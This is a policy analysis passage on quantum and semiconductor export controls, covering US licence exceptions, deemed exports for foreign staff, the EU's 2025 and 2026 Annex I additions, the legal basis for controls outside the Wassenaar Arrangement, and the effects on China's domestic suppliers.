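Under the December 2024 table, an American company can ship a dilution refrigerator powerful enough to fall under the controls to a laboratory in Oxford without applying for a licence, because the United Kingdom controls the same refrigerators. American rules still apply to the machine after it arrives. The laboratory can pass it on to a partner in Germany or Finland under the same exception, but needs an American licence to send it to Paris.

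The exception is narrow. For example, France controls quantum computers, so American companies can ship them there without applying for a licence. But France's 2024 order omits refrigerators, so a company must apply for a licence to send one there. Officials would presume approval, so the likely result is a delay and some paperwork. The EU's common list has since extended the refrigerator control to France, but the December 2024 table predates that change.

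Canada is in the same position as France. Canadian companies can send any of the items Canada newly controls to the United States without a permit, but American companies must apply for a licence to send a cryogenic refrigerator to Canada.

Officials would review an export to Singapore, which is in neither Group A:1 nor the two D groups, case by case, and would consider the risk that the refrigerator might end up helping the Chinese military. They would apply a presumption of denial to an export to a university in China, whatever the university planned to study.

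The Dutch government chose a simpler system, in which a destination's eligibility depended only on whether the government trusted it. Under the American system, eligibility also depends on whether the destination has adopted the same control. The Dutch general licence, set out in Staatscourant's *Nationale Algemene Uitvoervergunning NL900* (2024), covered every item on the new list for a fixed group of trusted countries outside the EU, including Switzerland, which the American table leaves out. A company had to register two weeks before first using the licence and keep records for seven years.

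### Foreign staff

American law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Without an exemption, a quantum computing company in Boston would need a licence before a Chinese engineer could work on its controlled designs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that this would be "devastating" for American quantum research. It noted that temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States and companies already struggle to find enough specialists. It therefore issued a general licence that lets staff from China, Russia and other D-group countries work with controlled quantum technology and software, including staff hired after the rule took effect. People on US government blacklists do not qualify.

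In return, employers must report this access every year and notify the agency within 30 days if such an employee leaves. The agency can still require a licence for an individual whose access worries it. It also asked companies what would happen if it withdrew the general licence, so it had not ruled out tighter rules.

The rules for GAAFET know-how are stricter. Employees from D-group countries, such as China, may keep their access, including to later versions of the technology, only if they were hired by 6 September 2024. Those hired later need a licence. A separate provision lets companies continue existing GAAFET work with partners in certain allied countries, again subject to annual reports.

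The exemption for quantum staff limits what the controls can achieve. A company needs a licence to send a qubit chip's production instructions to Beijing, but a Chinese citizen may learn them while working in its laboratory. The agency accepted that risk because it thought losing foreign researchers would damage the American lead more.

### Who led?

Spain legislated first, but the preamble to its order describes the new items as outside the multilateral regimes and identified by the Commission and the Council as especially relevant to preventing proliferation. The ministry published the draft order for comment on 1 March 2023, so work on a common approach had probably begun by early that year. The British government wrote in 2024 that it had "committed" to the controls along with "like-minded countries", which implies an agreement before April. The American agency attributed its rule to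 "extensive discussions with international partners".

The United States could have led those discussions even though it legislated late. The evidence for American pressure is strongest for chipmaking equipment. Bloomberg's *Dutch Government Unveils Measure That Curbs Exports of Quantum Technology* (2024) reported that Washington had been pushing the Netherlands to limit exports of that equipment. This supports an American role in the Dutch chipmaking controls, but is little evidence of who wanted the quantum ones.

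The Dutch minister gave other reasons. Klever (2024), in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, told parliament that the measures were "country-neutral", served national security, and would help keep a level playing field because other countries had taken similar steps. The regulation's explanatory note refers specifically to other EU states. A government under American pressure might have given the same reasons, so the letter does not rule out such pressure.

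The British list already contained every kind of item that the United States added to its own list five months later, in September 2024. This weakens the case that Washington simply set the terms. Together with the French numbering, it suggests that several governments had worked out a text beforehand and then enacted it at different speeds. It is not known which of them wrote the quantum entry.

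License Exception IEC gave other states a reason to adopt controls, since doing so would spare their companies and laboratories the wait for American licences. The number of recognised partners rose from eight to fourteen between September and December 2024. But the agency added Denmark and Finland only eleven days after its rule took effect, which left very little time to draft and pass a law in response. Both governments had probably decided to act before the rule appeared.

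## What the controls mean for multilateral export control

Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 came into force on 15 November 2025, giving EU member states a common set of controls to replace much of this patchwork. It added quantum computers, their supporting equipment and a range of chipmaking items to Annex I. The new entries are numbered as a "500 series" to distinguish them from those agreed by the international regimes. Hogan Lovells notes that Annex I had never before included items without such agreement. The regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so even governments that had never written a national list had to license these exports.

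National control lists still exist alongside Annex I. The Dutch government published changes to its own rules on 24 November 2025 and backdated them to 15 November. Other national entries remain, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

On 16 December 2025, the British government deleted its three national entries and moved their contents into Great Britain's version of the EU list. *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit, Britain's licensing office, lists 17 items that moved. All now have the EU's numbers, including quantum computers, which are 4A506. The office wanted to spare companies two sets of rules, because EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland. It also added six entries with no British predecessor, including lithography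 equipment and the protective films for EUV masks.

The Commission's September 2026 update appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 on 19 November and took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB. The update adds tools that deposit the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, equipment for EUV lithography and masks, machines that clean single wafers, and more types of processor. It also adds 3D printers for "energetic materials" (explosives and propellants). Spain already had national controls on these printers.

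British ministers put similar changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026, covering chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. They planned to bring the changes into force on 1 December, according to the blog Mr. Sanctions' copy of the official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). That would put Britain 11 days behind the EU, down from a month in 2025.

### The Commission's legal argument

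The Commission's limited power to amend Annex I comes from Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) contains an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Commission may amend Annex I to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes.
2. Member states have accepted commitments, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control the additional items.
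3. The Commission may therefore add those items, although the Arrangement has not listed them.

Article 17(1) supports the first premise because it refers to commitments that states have accepted, not to lists that a regime has adopted. In principle, a state could therefore accept a commitment before the Plenary lists the item. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) reports that lawyers often call this situation "Wassenaar minus one".

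The second premise is harder to defend. Wassenaar members commit to controlling the items on lists they adopt by consensus. If one member blocks an item and the others agree to control it anyway, they have made a commitment to each other, but not obviously as members of the Arrangement.

The words "as members of" limit the Commission's power, but the limit would mean very little if a joint declaration were enough to create a Wassenaar commitment. If all 27 governments wanted to control a drone part that nobody had ever raised at Wassenaar, they could call the control a Wassenaar commitment, and the Commission could add the part to Annex I.

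The Commission could reply that the 500-series items did come out of Wassenaar discussions, as SIPRI also reports. On this narrower reading, a commitment counts only if members proposed and supported the item in the Arrangement. This limit is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check whether an item meets it because the discussions are confidential. The memorandum does not include the text of the member states' May 2025 notice or a list of the items it covered.

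Some chipmaking entries fit the argument poorly. Lithography machines and several other tools were already on the Dutch list of June 2023, which grew out of talks with the United States and Japan. Wassenaar members may have discussed the same tools, but the Dutch list is not evidence that they did.

Cyprus is a smaller difficulty. It belongs to the EU but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted the commitments as a Wassenaar member. The memorandum may allow for this by describing the commitments as ones that member states accepted "also" as Wassenaar members. The difficulty matters little, since ordinary Wassenaar updates to Annex I have always applied in Cyprus.

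The Commission sent the draft documents to the European Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025, only 13 days after the notice. Officials had probably already written the entries and needed the notice mainly to satisfy Article 17(1). The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and neither did. A political challenge is therefore unlikely, but an exporter who lost a sale could still raise the legal question in court, because the lack of an objection does not extend the Commission's delegated power.

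The Commission used the same reasoning for the 2026 update. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) cites such commitments alongside regime decisions and asks to keep the power for another five years. The original five-year term began on 9 September 2021, so it ended just before the Commission announced the update on 14 September 2026. The update may depend on the extension.

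EU lawmakers could remove the difficulty by giving the Commission an explicit power to add items without a regime's agreement. Ghebregergis and colleagues expect the current review of the dual-use regulation to consider faster, autonomous EU controls. The Commission invited public comments for that review from 23 July to 15 October 2026, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*.

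### The case that matching lists restore what the veto removed

A control works only if other suppliers refuse the same sale. After the United Kingdom denied a licence for equipment from Oxford Instruments, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly bought dilution refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors, because Finland had not yet fully implemented its controls. Oxford Instruments and Bluefors lead the small group of companies that make these machines on an industrial scale, so a gap between British and Finnish law was enough to make the British refusal ineffective. The example comes from a 2026 analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*.

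For quantum computers, matching lists have closed most such gaps. The EU regulation binds 26 Wassenaar members. The United States and the six non-EU partners in its country table bring the total to 33 of the Arrangement's 42 members. The other nine include Russia, India, South Korea and Switzerland, and some of the nine may have added controls since the table appeared. A Wassenaar listing would have covered all 42 members, at least in principle.

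Trade among partners has also become easier. Besides the American licence exception, exporters can now use EU001, a general EU authorisation that covers exports of most Annex I items to ten partners, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. EU001 became available when the controls moved from national lists into Annex I. Under the national lists, each EU state had to write its own general licence, as the Dutch did.

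The claim that plurilateral controls are faster is weaker. The quantum entries took 29 months to get from the Spanish list to Annex I. The EU now adds such items to Annex I in the same annual update as changes that Wassenaar has agreed, so both arrive at about the same pace. This is much faster than waiting for Russia to lift a veto, but no faster than Wassenaar when its members agree.

Elias Huber criticizes the quantum controls but considers alignment among partners crucial. In *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 guest commentary for RUSI, he argues that alignment makes controls more effective and limits the harm to the countries imposing them. He adds that following American controls closely leaves the United Kingdom less room to set its own rules.

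### The case that they weaken the regime

Wassenaar members must report a sale that a partner had refused, but only if the item is listed, so Finland would not have had to report the Bluefors sale to the other members. Allied governments can exchange this information privately, and EU members share their refusals with each other, but neither practice covers all 42 members.

The plurilateral process is also less transparent. Wassenaar keeps its discussions confidential too, but it has known members, a chair and a published procedure. The group behind the quantum entry has none of these, and its governments at first refused to explain the thresholds. According to The Quantum Insider, the US government now promotes coordination through the Quantum Development Group, a coalition of 13 countries. This may move more of the work away from Wassenaar. In the process's defence, the finished lists are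 public, and American officials eventually published a rationale, which Wassenaar does not normally do.

Uneven adoption was a strong objection to the national controls in December 2024, but the EU and British changes have since removed many of the differences between national lists. Other differences may remain, and new ones may appear because governments can still add national entries.

Cho and Shagina report that part of the world's capacity to produce silicon-28 is in Russia and China. Because these suppliers are outside the national controls, the controls on high-purity silicon can achieve less, but a Wassenaar listing would not have bound China either. The choice between national controls and a Wassenaar listing matters more for members such as India and South Korea, which would have taken on a commitment if Wassenaar had listed the items.

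The most serious concern is that governments will stop trying to reach consensus. When Wassenaar was the only route to a shared list, a state that wanted a new control had to persuade every other member and perhaps accept a narrower text. Allies that can adopt the control without consensus have less reason to make concessions. Russia also gains less by bargaining, since its veto no longer prevents most of the main suppliers from acting. India and other members outside the allied group may face rules they had no part in writing. Wassenaar could then continue for years, revising old entries while governments make the important decisions elsewhere.

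The Plenary's 2025 decisions included no reported new controls, which is consistent with that prediction but equally consistent with Russia having blocked more proposals. The order of events supports the allies' case, because on the best available account the veto came before the national lists. Waiting would have left the items without a common control. The allies have not abandoned the Arrangement either, since the EU and British updates of 2026 put its 2025 decisions into law alongside the plurilateral items.

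The change in the controls' purpose may do more lasting damage than the change in their format. Cho and Shagina describe the quantum controls as "anticipatory containment", an attempt to slow strategic rivals before the technology reaches the market. Wassenaar officially aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and sensitive technology, and its founders dropped COCOM's East-West focus. Members that expect to be treated as rivals have little reason to agree to containment. If Cho and Shagina are right, these items would be hard to bring back into Wassenaar even if relations with Russia improved. Governments dispute the containment description; the Dutch minister, for example, called the Dutch measures "country-neutral".

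The United States still acts alone on AI chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced licence requirements for supplying advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power.

### Effects on trade and on China

EU governments rarely refuse licences. In 2024 they granted 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 refusals, worth €0.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). China was the largest destination for individual licences by value, at €9.6 billion, or 36% of the total. Equipment for making and testing chips made up 9% of the value of individual and general authorisations combined.

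These figures provide little evidence about the new controls because they cover all dual-use items, have no separate category for quantum technology and predate the 500 series. They also leave out sales that companies never pursued because they expected a refusal or a long wait. The same statistics for 2026 would be more useful, but they may be slow to appear, since the 2024 figures were not published until June 2026.

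The European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) wants faster licensing and has asked the EU to extend EU001 to South Korea. But QuIC's paper contains no data on how long licences take, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls*. The request for South Korea is easier to support without such data. EU governments approved €2.6 billion of dual-use exports to the country under individual licences in 2024, so exporters already handle a lot of paperwork for a destination that few would consider hostile.

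The clearest reported effect of the controls in China is that they helped domestic suppliers. Huber explains in the RUSI commentary that these suppliers had struggled mainly to persuade laboratories to choose unproven local equipment over established foreign brands. The controls made foreign equipment harder to get and its repair less certain, so laboratories turned to local companies and helped them improve. For example, Cho and Shagina report that within two years of the first controls, QuantumCTek and the Anhui Quantum Computing Engineering Research Centre had begun factory production of dilution refrigerators developed in China.

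It is unclear how much of this the controls caused. Huber writes that government support and signs of coming American controls, visible as early as 2018, had laid the basis for a Chinese supply chain years earlier, so some of these factories might have opened anyway. The start of production also does not show that Chinese refrigerators match those from Bluefors or Oxford Instruments in cooling power, reliability or price. Huber accepts that the controls slow Chinese quantum research for a time, and objects mainly to their long-run effects.

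The disagreement is partly about whether quantum computing has choke points, meaning parts that only a few companies can supply. Cho and Shagina think it does and name refrigerators, silicon-28 and control electronics. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su of the University of Macau argue that the industry is too young to have established ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*. Refrigerators are a good test because so few companies make them. If Chinese laboratories can replace them within a few years, controls on lasers and other widely available parts will probably achieve even less.

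China also restricts exports, including quantum encryption and cryogenic technology for temperatures below 6 K. These controls show that China and the allied countries depend on each other, but not that China adopted them in response to the allied lists. China's best-documented recent retaliation, which had a different cause, came in July 2026, when its commerce ministry banned dual-use exports to 14 EU organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. A ministry spokesperson said the ban was a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).
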